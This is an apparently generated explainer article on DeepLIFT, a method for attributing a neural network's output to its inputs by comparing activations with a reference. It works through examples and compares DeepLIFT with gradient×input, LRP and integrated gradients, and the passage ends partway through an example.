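# DeepLIFT: explaining a neural network's output by tracing activation differences from a reference

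## What does a gradient miss about why a network gave its output?

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input, such as a pixel in an image or a letter in a DNA sequence, a number for its share of that output. The user picks a second, neutral set of inputs, and DeepLIFT traces how the network's internal values differ between it and the original. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) presented a first version, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) revised it into the form that most later work cites. Both papers begin with a weakness of the gradient, a popular tool at the time, which can be exactly zero for an input that matters a great deal to the output.

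### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers. Each layer is a row of units, and each unit holds a number, its activation. To compute unit j, the network multiplies the activation xᵢ of every unit in the layer before by a weight wⱼᵢ, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ

The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to zⱼ. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that only the input varies. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

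A classifier's last layer computes one score per class, called the logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually target the logit. One reason, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to match a class, is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Another reason is that a probability near 1 barely changes with the logit. With two classes, a small change in the logit changes the probability p by only p(1 − p) times as much, and this factor is about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

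An attribution divides one output among the inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses x₁ to x_N for a network's inputs and S for the output the user picks, such as the logit for "rooster". The attribution is a list of N numbers, one contribution per input. A contribution is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

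### Sensitivity is not attribution

The gradient is the list of derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output S changes as one input xᵢ changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. So they took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (the largest across the channels, for a pixel with three colour channels) and called the resulting image a saliency map.

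These maps are useful for locating objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them for this in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with a network trained only on image labels, and got an error of 46.4%. That was well behind the winner's 29.9%, but better than the 50.0% of their own fully supervised entry a year earlier. Still, they define what a map shows narrowly, as the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most.

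A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, which can differ greatly from how much each input contributed. Ancona and colleagues use a model of someone's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10. But if the investor put 100,000 into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, then x₁ supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000, even though x₂ has the larger derivative.

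A gradient measures sensitivity, in units of output per unit of input, while an attribution is in units of output, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) note in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. In a regression test in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the gradient scored three inputs with linear effects at about 1 each time. Those scores are correct as slopes, but they don't show how much each input added to a given prediction. The scores also don't add up to the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common variant that squares the derivatives, whose sum is then the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the function is at that point. For a picture of a rooster, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*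 (2017), such a map marks the pixels to change to make the picture look more or less like a rooster to the network, which doesn't explain why the network called it a rooster.

### Two simple ways to get a contribution

The obvious fix is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is called gradient×input. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper motivates it as an estimate of how much of the output is due to an input not being zero, assuming that the slope at the actual input holds all the way to zero. The product has the right unit and keeps the sign. In the investment model it gives 105,000 and 10,000, which is exactly right because the model is linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a linear model any attribution meeting a few standard conditions must equal gradient×input. On smooth nonlinear models, such an attribution differs from gradient×input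 by a remainder, and the problems with gradient×input come from that remainder.

The other way is to set one input to zero (or some other neutral value), leave the rest unchanged, run the network again, and record how far the output falls: S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0). Zeiler and Fergus did this with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering one part of a picture at a time to see which parts the classifier relied on. Geneticists do the same on a computer by changing single letters of a DNA sequence. One-at-a-time perturbation has a clear meaning because it measures a real change in the output instead of estimating one. But it is slow, since every input needs its own run. Ancona and colleagues mention versions that take hours for a single image.

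### An output that has levelled off

Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) built a tiny network on which all of these fail. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

With the inputs either off (0) or on (1), there are four cases.

| i₁ | i₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is on if at least one input is on. In the last row, both inputs are 1 and so is y. The input to the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, well below zero, so a tiny change in i₁ or i₂ leaves h at 0. The derivatives of h and y with respect to both inputs are therefore zero. (One passage of the 2017 paper mistakenly puts the zero at the step from h to y, but y always falls by 1 when h rises by 1. The zero comes from the ReLU.) Gradient×input multiplies those zeros by 1 and also gets zeros. Perturbation gives zeros too,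 because switching off either input alone leaves the other on and y at 1. Every score is zero, even though turning on the two inputs raised y from 0 to 1.

When both inputs are 0.4, y is 0.8, and gradient×input credits 0.4 to each input, which accounts for all of y. When both are 0.6, y has reached its maximum of 1, and gradient×input credits zero to each. The credit from perturbation falls more slowly as the inputs rise together. At 0.6 each input still gets 0.4, for a total of 0.8 out of 1, and the credit reaches zero only when each input is large enough to hold y at 1 by itself.

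Gradients and perturbation fail for different reasons. The gradient fails when the function is flat at the input, which can happen even with a single input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, with a derivative of zero. Perturbation handles that case, because setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. It fails when two inputs are redundant, so that each can do the job of the other. Its zeros in the last row of the table correctly show that neither input was necessary, but they don't fully explain why y is 1.

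Smooth functions have the same problem in a milder form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient×input accounts for about 3% of the rise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, describes similar near-flat stretches in GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

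This also happens outside toy examples. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) tested a small trained network that reads handwritten digits on ten images of a 0, the five it was surest about and the five it was least sure about. On the surest five, the saliency and gradient×input maps were almost blank. Integrated gradients, a related method that averages the slope along a path from a neutral image to the actual one, still produced a clear map. Ten images of one digit is a small sample, and the paper traces the blankness to saturation in the final layer, so some of it may come from the conversion to probabilities and not from the hidden layers. Still, blank maps are a problem here because people often want confident predictions explained.

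Redundancy is also easy to find in real networks. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the resulting map depended heavily on the size of the square, and only the larger squares brought out the main subject. A small square may leave enough of the animal visible for the score to stay high. Internal parts of a network can also be redundant. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) removed certain parts of small number-sorting networks. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

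### An output that has only just switched on

A gradient can also give a wrong answer when it isn't zero. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper's other example is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so y = max(0, x − 10). The output y stays at 0 until x reaches 10, then increases by the same amount as x.

| x | y | Gradient | Gradient×input | Credited to the bias | Fall in y if x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
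| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 15 | −10 | 5 |

Between the first two rows, x rises by 0.2 and y by 0.1, while the gradient×input score for x jumps from 0 to 10.1. The scores still sum to y, because the bias is assigned −10 and 10.1 − 10 = 0.1. But the bias is a constant, so it can't explain why one input produced a different output from another. It was also present at x = 9.9, where it was assigned 0. For every x above 10, the score for x overshoots y by exactly 10.

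The cause is gradient×input's assumption that the slope at the actual input holds all the way to zero. Extended back from x = 10.1, the line reaches −10 at x = 0, whereas the real function stops falling once its output reaches 0. The assumption errs in the other direction in the levelled-off network, where the line stays flat but the real function falls as the input approaches zero.

Perturbation gets this example right. Setting x to 0 lowers y by 0.1 in the second row and by 5 in the third, with no jump in x's contribution and nothing assigned to the bias. The method compares the outputs at the two values of x, so the shape of the curve between them doesn't affect the result. With only one input, there is also no redundant input to mask the effect of x.

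### Comparing with a reference

This suggests still comparing the outputs at two points, but no longer changing one input at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues call the neutral input the reference, and DeepLIFT tries to explain the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference. For the network with two inputs, a reference of (0, 0) gives a difference of 1, which DeepLIFT divides between the inputs. For the ReLU with the bias, a reference of x = 0 gives a difference of 0.1 at x = 10.1, and the difference grows smoothly from there.

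Comparing activations with a reference can also show the effect of an inactive unit. In an example from the 2016 paper, a hidden ReLU has an activation of 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input, and the output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The output fell because the ReLU is off, but the gradient misses this because the derivatives are zero when the ReLU is off.

Someone has to choose the reference. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this additive kind needs one, whether or not its users mention it; for gradient×input, it is an input of all zeros. The choice can change which inputs get credit. Mamalakis and colleagues consider Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where Y = 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but they credit X₂ because the whole of Y comes from the cosine. Their answer depends on an unstated reference. X₂ accounts for the full 1 if the reference is X₂ =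 π/2, where the cosine is 0, but for none of it if the reference is X₂ = 0, because X₂ has not changed.

A reference determines how much change in the output there is to explain, but not how to divide that change among the inputs. Comparing outputs alone can't divide it in the network with two inputs, because moving either one back to its reference value still leaves y at 1. But the number going into the ReLU, 1 − i₁ − i₂, fell from 1 on the reference to −1, and each input lowered it by 1 before the ReLU cut it off at 0. DeepLIFT therefore compares every hidden unit with its own value on the reference, and uses those differences to pass the change in y back to the inputs.

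## How does DeepLIFT carry a difference back through the hidden layers?

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the actual input and once on the reference, and records every unit's activation in both runs. A unit's difference-from-reference, Δ, is its activation on the actual input minus its activation on the reference. DeepLIFT then works backward from the output, one operation at a time, as backpropagation does to compute a gradient. Backpropagation uses the slope of each operation at the actual input, but where an operation is nonlinear, DeepLIFT replaces that slope with a ratio of the recorded differences. This gives every unit a number that, multiplied by the unit's Δ, is the unit's share of the change in the output.

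### Contributions and multipliers

Call the output t, so that Δt is the change to explain. Take a set of units x₁ to xₙ that together determine t, such as all the inputs or all the units in one hidden layer. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions of these units, C(xᵢ→t), to add up to the change in t:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ→t) = Δt

This property, called summation-to-delta, holds for one complete set of units at a time. Adding up the contributions of two successive layers would count the same change twice, so the 2016 paper requires that no smaller part of the set be enough to determine t.

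The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

m(xᵢ→t) = C(xᵢ→t) / Δxᵢ

The multiplier is like a derivative, but it is calculated over the whole difference between the reference and the actual input instead of an infinitely small step. Like a derivative, it must be multiplied by Δxᵢ to give an attribution.

An input equal to its reference value therefore always gets a contribution of zero. In tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, a guide to a software library for DNA models, several letters inside an important DNA pattern score zero because the single shuffled sequence used as the reference happens to have the same letters in those places.

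Many ways of dividing Δt among the inputs satisfy summation-to-delta. If Δt is 1 and there are two inputs, their contributions could be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 7 and −6. DeepLIFT determines the division using a rule for each kind of operation and a rule for combining them.

### Rules for single operations

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, which include fully connected and convolutional layers. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then subtracting the reference run from the actual run gives

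Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ

Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ to Δy, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ, just as in a gradient. The bias b is the same in both runs and cancels out of Δy, so DeepLIFT assigns it no contribution. It still affects the scores indirectly, because it helps determine where y falls on the next nonlinearity in each run.

The Rescale rule covers a nonlinearity with a single input, y = f(x), such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. Since x is the only input, summation-to-delta leaves no choice: x gets all of Δy, and the multiplier is

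m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

This is the slope of the line from the reference point to the actual point on the graph of f. A ReLU has four cases.

| ReLU on the reference | ReLU on the actual input | Derivative at the actual input | Rescale multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| off | on | 1 | between 0 and 1 |

In a ReLU network, DeepLIFT differs from the gradient only at units that switch on or off between the reference and the actual input. If no unit switches, DeepLIFT's scores equal the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the reference.

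Dividing by Δx is numerically unstable when Δx is very small. The ratio approaches the derivative as Δx shrinks, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative instead. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, uses the derivative when Δx is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ in size.

This substitution matters when a unit's inputs change in ways that cancel, leaving the unit with a Δ of zero. Suppose one input raised x by 3, another lowered it by 3, and the ReLU is on in both runs. The derivative is 1, so using it as the multiplier gives the inputs scores of 3 and −3, which add up to zero but show that the inputs pushed x in opposite directions. A multiplier of 0 would give the same total, but it would hide both effects by giving each input a score of zero.

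### Combining the multipliers

Suppose the inputs xᵢ feed a layer of hidden units yⱼ, and these feed the output t. The rules above give the multiplier from each input to each hidden unit and from each hidden unit to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues combine them with what they call the chain rule for multipliers:

m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

In words, multiply along each path from the input to the output, then add up the paths. It takes only a few lines to show that the contributions still sum to Δt:

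Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→t)

= Σᵢ Δxᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→yⱼ)

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · Δyⱼ

= Δt

The third line only changes the order of addition. The fourth holds because the contributions to each hidden unit add up to that unit's Δ, and the last holds because the contributions to the output add up to its Δ in the same way. In a deeper network, the argument repeats layer by layer.

One unit's activation may feed several later parts of a network. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) extends DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier with a recurrent memory, and proves the summation property for a network with such branches. Every operation has to preserve the sum locally. Where several later operations use the same value, their multipliers have to be added together once before the backward pass continues.

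The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, unlike the ordinary chain rule, which is a theorem about derivatives. The proof shows that this definition is consistent with summation-to-delta, but not that it is the only rule that is. The underlying assumption is easier to see in the 2016 paper, where a unit receives credit from each later unit in proportion to how much of that later unit's Δ it supplied. If an input accounts for a third of the change in a hidden unit, it gets a third of that unit's credit. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it is a convention. Kakati and Puhan call the preserved sum "an accounting property" and point out that it doesn't make the attribution unique or causally valid.

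### Two worked examples

In the levelled-off network from the previous section, call the number that goes into the ReLU z:

z = 1 − i₁ − i₂

h = max(0, z)

y = 1 − h

With both inputs at 1 and a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gets the following values.

| Quantity | On the reference | On the actual input | Δ | Multiplier to y | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
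| h | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The backward pass computes the multipliers from the output back to the inputs. The hidden unit h enters y with a weight of −1, so by the Linear rule its multiplier is −1. At the ReLU, the Rescale rule gives Δh/Δz = −1/−2 = 0.5, so the multiplier from z to y is 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. Each input enters z with a weight of −1, so its multiplier is −1 × −0.5 = 0.5. Each input changed by 1 and therefore contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the full change in y. The gradient fails at the ReLU because it is 0 there instead of 0.5.

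The scores also change smoothly as the inputs grow. When both inputs are 0.4, the ReLU is on in both runs and each input gets 0.4, the same as with gradient×input. When both are 0.6, z falls by 1.2 and h by 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is about 0.83. Each input then gets 0.5, whereas gradient×input gives each one zero.

When the inputs are unequal, DeepLIFT splits the change in y in proportion to how far each one moved z. At i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 0.5, i₁ gets two thirds and i₂ gets one third. One could argue that i₁ should get more, because it would have brought y to 1 alone. Summation-to-delta doesn't rule this out, because other splits can also add up to 1.

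The other example was a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = max(0, x − 10). With a reference of x = 0, the ReLU receives −10 on the reference and x − 10 on the actual input. The bias cancels when we subtract, so the difference is x.

| x | Δy | Multiplier | DeepLIFT contribution | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 | 5 | 15 |

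The multiplier rises gradually from 0 as x passes 10, and the contribution always equals the change in y. The example tests whether DeepLIFT avoids the jump in gradient×input, but because it has only one input, it can't test how well DeepLIFT divides credit among inputs.

Contributions can be negative. In the 2016 paper's example of a hidden ReLU that switches off, the output falls from 0.5 on the reference to 0.1. DeepLIFT assigns one third of the −0.4 to the first input and two thirds to the second, or about −0.13 and −0.27. According to the documentation for kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the DeepLIFT authors' own code, a negative score means that the input pushed the output below its reference value, not that the input is unimportant. Unimportant inputs have scores near zero.

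### Scores for hidden units

The backward pass computes a multiplier for every hidden unit on its way to the inputs. Multiplying each by the unit's Δ gives a contribution for every hidden unit too, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes. In the levelled-off network, h has a multiplier of −1 and a Δ of −1, so its contribution is 1. It is the only hidden unit and accounts for the whole change.

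In a wider network, the contributions in each full layer add up to the same Δt. Kakati and Puhan used this to check their method inside VMamba. They compared the sum with its target at 138 points in a smaller version of the model and 194 in a larger one. The worst relative error was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error in double-precision arithmetic.

Hidden units can have contributions much larger than the output change they explain. Suppose a network computes y = h₁ − h₂ from a single input x, where h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). When x is 3 and its reference is 0, h₁ is 3 above its reference value, h₂ is 2 above and y is 1 above. h₁ contributes 3 to the change in y, and h₂ contributes −2. Adding up the two paths gives x a multiplier of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and a contribution of 1/3 × 3 = 1.

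Another network, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), computes the same function for any x of at least 0. Its one hidden unit has a contribution of 1. The score for x is 1 in both networks, but the hidden scores differ because the networks calculate the output differently. A hidden contribution therefore describes a particular network's internal calculation, and a large one doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the output, because other units can offset it.

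Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* distinguishes layer attribution, which measures how much each hidden unit contributed to the network's output, from neuron attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to one hidden unit's activation. DeepLIFT can do both. For neuron attribution, the backward pass starts at the hidden unit instead of the output. kundajelab suggests that on some image tasks, scores for a higher convolutional layer may work better than scores for pixels.

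### Which output to explain

Shrikumar and colleagues give another reason to explain a classifier's logit instead of its probability. In their example, the logit is y = x₁ + x₂ and the probability is o = σ(y), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both inputs are zero at the reference, so the reference probability is 0.5. The probability can therefore rise by no more than 0.5, and all the inputs have to share that increase.

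| x₁ | x₂ | Contributions to the probability | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

From the first row to the second, x₁ and its contribution to the logit both double, but its contribution to the probability halves. Someone comparing contributions to the probability across inputs would wrongly conclude that x₁ mattered less in the second case. (The paper says the probability is close to 0 in the second case, but it should say close to 1.)

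The original DeepLIFT code targets the logit by default. Captum computes scores for whichever number the model returns, and the example on its *DeepLift* documentation page uses a classifier that returns probabilities. To get scores for the logit of such a model, a user has to give Captum a version without the final step that converts logits to probabilities.

With several classes there is another complication. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An input that raises every logit by 4 has no effect on the prediction, but it would still get a contribution of 4 to each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average contribution over the n classes:

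C′(x→cᵢ) = C(x→cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x→cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the logit of class i. Contributions of 4, 4 and 4 become zeros, and contributions of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The corrected scores for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the average change across all the logits, instead of the change in its logit alone. This is closer to what a user means by asking why the network preferred one class.

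Computing the correction directly takes a backward pass for every class. The 2016 paper avoids this by changing the weights into the softmax layer. For each unit, it takes the mean of the weights connecting that unit to the n logits and subtracts it from each of those weights. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one backward pass then gives the corrected scores for a class. kundajelab still recommends this shortcut.

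### Cost, and checking the result

Ancona and colleagues showed that the Rescale version needs only a small change to an ordinary gradient computation. The chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the one for gradients, and the Linear rule uses the same weights, so a programmer only has to replace the derivative at each nonlinearity with Δoutput/Δinput. Captum does this, running the input and the reference together as one batch and then making a single backward pass.

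One explanation with one reference therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how many inputs there are. By comparison, testing every possible single-letter change in a DNA sequence takes three forward passes per letter, according to tangermeme's tutorial, or 6,000 for the 2,000-letter sequences in its examples. DeepLIFT's computation grows instead with the number of references and the number of outputs to explain, since each output needs its own backward pass. One of the tutorial's runs uses 20 shuffled references, which takes about 20 times as much computation as one reference but still far less than 6,000 passes.

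The number of passes doesn't fully determine the running time, though. On the smaller VMamba model, Kakati and Puhan's method took 2.17 seconds per image with one reference and 8.66 seconds with four references processed one at a time. Processing the four together cut this to 3.17 seconds but needed about four times as much memory. Gradient×input took 0.027 seconds. Kakati and Puhan attribute their method's longer running time mainly to double-precision arithmetic and the separate backward pass for each reference, so a faster implementation might reduce the difference.

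Summation-to-delta also provides a simple test for bugs, which is to check that the scores add up to Δt. In the tutorial's example, the total differed from Δt by about 10⁻⁶ or less on an ordinary processor and by up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a graphics processor. With the Rescale rule deliberately turned off at the ReLUs, the differences rose to between about 2 and 12. The same mistake can easily happen by accident, because the library treats any operation it doesn't recognise as linear.

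But passing the test doesn't prove that the scores are right. Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in their own code, one of which was a wrong derivative for units with a Δ of zero. The sum still came out correctly because a unit with a Δ of zero passes back scores that cancel, whatever its multiplier. They caught the fault with a second test, which moves the reference very close to the actual input and checks that the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient.

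### From the 2016 version to the 2017 version

Both papers treat weighted sums and single-input nonlinearities in essentially the same way. The main addition in the 2017 paper is RevealCancel, an optional rule for nonlinearities that treats positive and negative contributions separately. To support this rule, the paper splits every Δ into a positive and a negative part. Under the Rescale rule, both parts get the same multiplier, so the split doesn't affect the scores.

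The papers also handle DNA differently. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, one for each of A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues used a reference of all zeros, which is not a real sequence. They shifted the first layer's weights and biases beforehand so that an all-zero position had the same effect as the average of the four letters. In 2017 they changed the reference instead, either filling each position with the expected frequency of each letter or using several shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averaging the scores.

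Most later software implements only the Rescale rule, and recent work still uses it unchanged. For example, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the rule to models that flag suspicious network traffic and changes only how the reference is chosen.

One of three open questions at the end of the 2017 paper is how to pass credit through an operation that outputs the largest of its inputs, which many image networks use to shrink their layers. The 2016 paper gives all the credit to the input that is largest in the actual run. This breaks down when a different input is largest on the reference. Suppose a falls from 5 on the reference to 1, while b stays at 2. The maximum falls from 5 to 2, and the 2016 rule credits b with the change of −3. But b has a Δ of 0, so its multiplier would be −3 divided by 0. Using the gradient, as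 the 2017 paper does, gives both inputs a score of zero, which leaves the −3 unaccounted for.

Captum now credits the input that was largest on the reference if the maximum fell, and the input that is largest in the actual run if the maximum rose. In this example a gets −3, as it should, because it is the only input that changed. The credited input always moves in the same direction as the maximum, so the division by zero can't occur.

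Another open question was how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps. Many of them multiply two changing activations, and neither the Linear nor the Rescale rule covers such a product. The 2016 paper proposed a rule for products, but the 2017 paper left it out.

The last question was how to find a good reference from the data. The 2017 paper suggests asking what the user wants to measure differences against, and trying several references if the answer isn't clear. kundajelab's documentation still describes finding the best reference as an open problem.

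## How is DeepLIFT related to integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values?

Three other well-known methods divide a network's output, or the change in it, among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backward through the layers, much as DeepLIFT does. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over inputs between the reference and the actual input, regardless of how the network is divided into layers. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average effect of switching an input from its reference value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched one at a time. On some networks these methods agree exactly with DeepLIFT, and when they disagree, it is usually because of an assumption built into DeepLIFT's rules.

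### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP dates from 2015, a year before the first DeepLIFT paper. It gives every unit a relevance R, starting with the output, whose relevance is its own value S(x). Each unit j then passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each one supplied of zⱼ, the number that went into j's nonlinearity:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Because zⱼ includes the bias, the bias also receives some of the relevance, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output minus the relevance assigned to the biases. Implementations add a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so this basic rule is called ε-LRP.

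*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every unit fixed at zero, so the user doesn't choose a reference. This differs from giving DeepLIFT a reference input of zeros, because biases usually make some hidden units nonzero for that input. In the levelled-off network, for example, h is 1 when both inputs are 0.

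Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP, like the Rescale rule, is ordinary backpropagation with a different quantity in place of each nonlinearity's slope f′(z). In the table, x′ is the reference input and z′ is the value of z for that input.

| Method | Used in place of f′(z) | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | f′(z) itself | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

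The last row is the average slope of the nonlinearity between z′ and z. The LRP row takes a short proof by induction, which ignores ε. Suppose unit j's relevance is its activation f(zⱼ) times some modified derivative Dⱼ. The share it passes to unit i is then

(wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) · f(zⱼ) · Dⱼ = xᵢ · wⱼᵢ · (f(zⱼ) / zⱼ) · Dⱼ

which is i's activation times the modified derivative one layer further back.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as its derivative. Basic LRP on a ReLU network is therefore equivalent to gradient×input, and it fails in the same ways on the levelled-off network and on the ReLU with a bias of −10. Sarpong and Commey state this equivalence only for networks without biases, but Ancona and colleagues prove it more generally by letting biases take a share of the relevance. In a network with no biases, LRP also agrees with DeepLIFT when the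 reference is all zeros, because every hidden ReLU then outputs zero on the reference.

With a sigmoid, f(z)/z is no longer an average slope, because the sigmoid is 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful scores on digit classifiers built with sigmoids or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels.

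People who use LRP today often choose other rules, which this equivalence doesn't cover. For example, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) studies the αβ-rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then weights the two parts by α and −β, where α − β = 1.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the reference to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way:

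IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The derivative is taken at x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), so integrated gradients also has the summation-to-delta property. In the levelled-off network with both inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets a score of 0.5, the same as with DeepLIFT.

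Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point needs its own gradient computation, whereas DeepLIFT needs one backward pass.

Both methods use average slopes, but integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network, while the Rescale rule averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages. In two cases this makes no difference, however far the reference is from the input:

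- The network has one hidden layer followed by a weighted sum. As the input moves along the straight line, the number going into each hidden unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average slope along the path is exactly the Rescale multiplier.
- The network uses only ReLUs, has no biases, and the reference is all zeros. Multiplying the input by α then multiplies every activation by α, so no ReLU switches on or off along the way and the gradient stays constant. Integrated gradients, Rescale, basic LRP and gradient×input all give the same scores.

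In deeper networks with biases, a later unit's input can change at a varying rate or reverse direction along the path, and the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. For such networks, Sarpong and Commey show only that Rescale and integrated gradients coincide in the limit as the difference between input and reference shrinks. Their result requires a network of linear layers and nonlinearities that never change direction, with no skip connections, concatenation or attention. The guarantee is weak because both methods reduce in that limit to the gradient times the input's difference from the reference, which reveals little about whether they agree for a reference as distant as a black image.

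In experiments, however, Ancona and colleagues got such similar results for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients that they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of integrated gradients. They removed random sets of inputs from networks for digits, photographs and film reviews, and checked how well the summed scores tracked the change in output. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies activations together, where the Rescale scores no longer added up to the change in output because the version they tested had no special rule for products.

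### Two networks that compute the same function

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Its example is the following pair:

First network: y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

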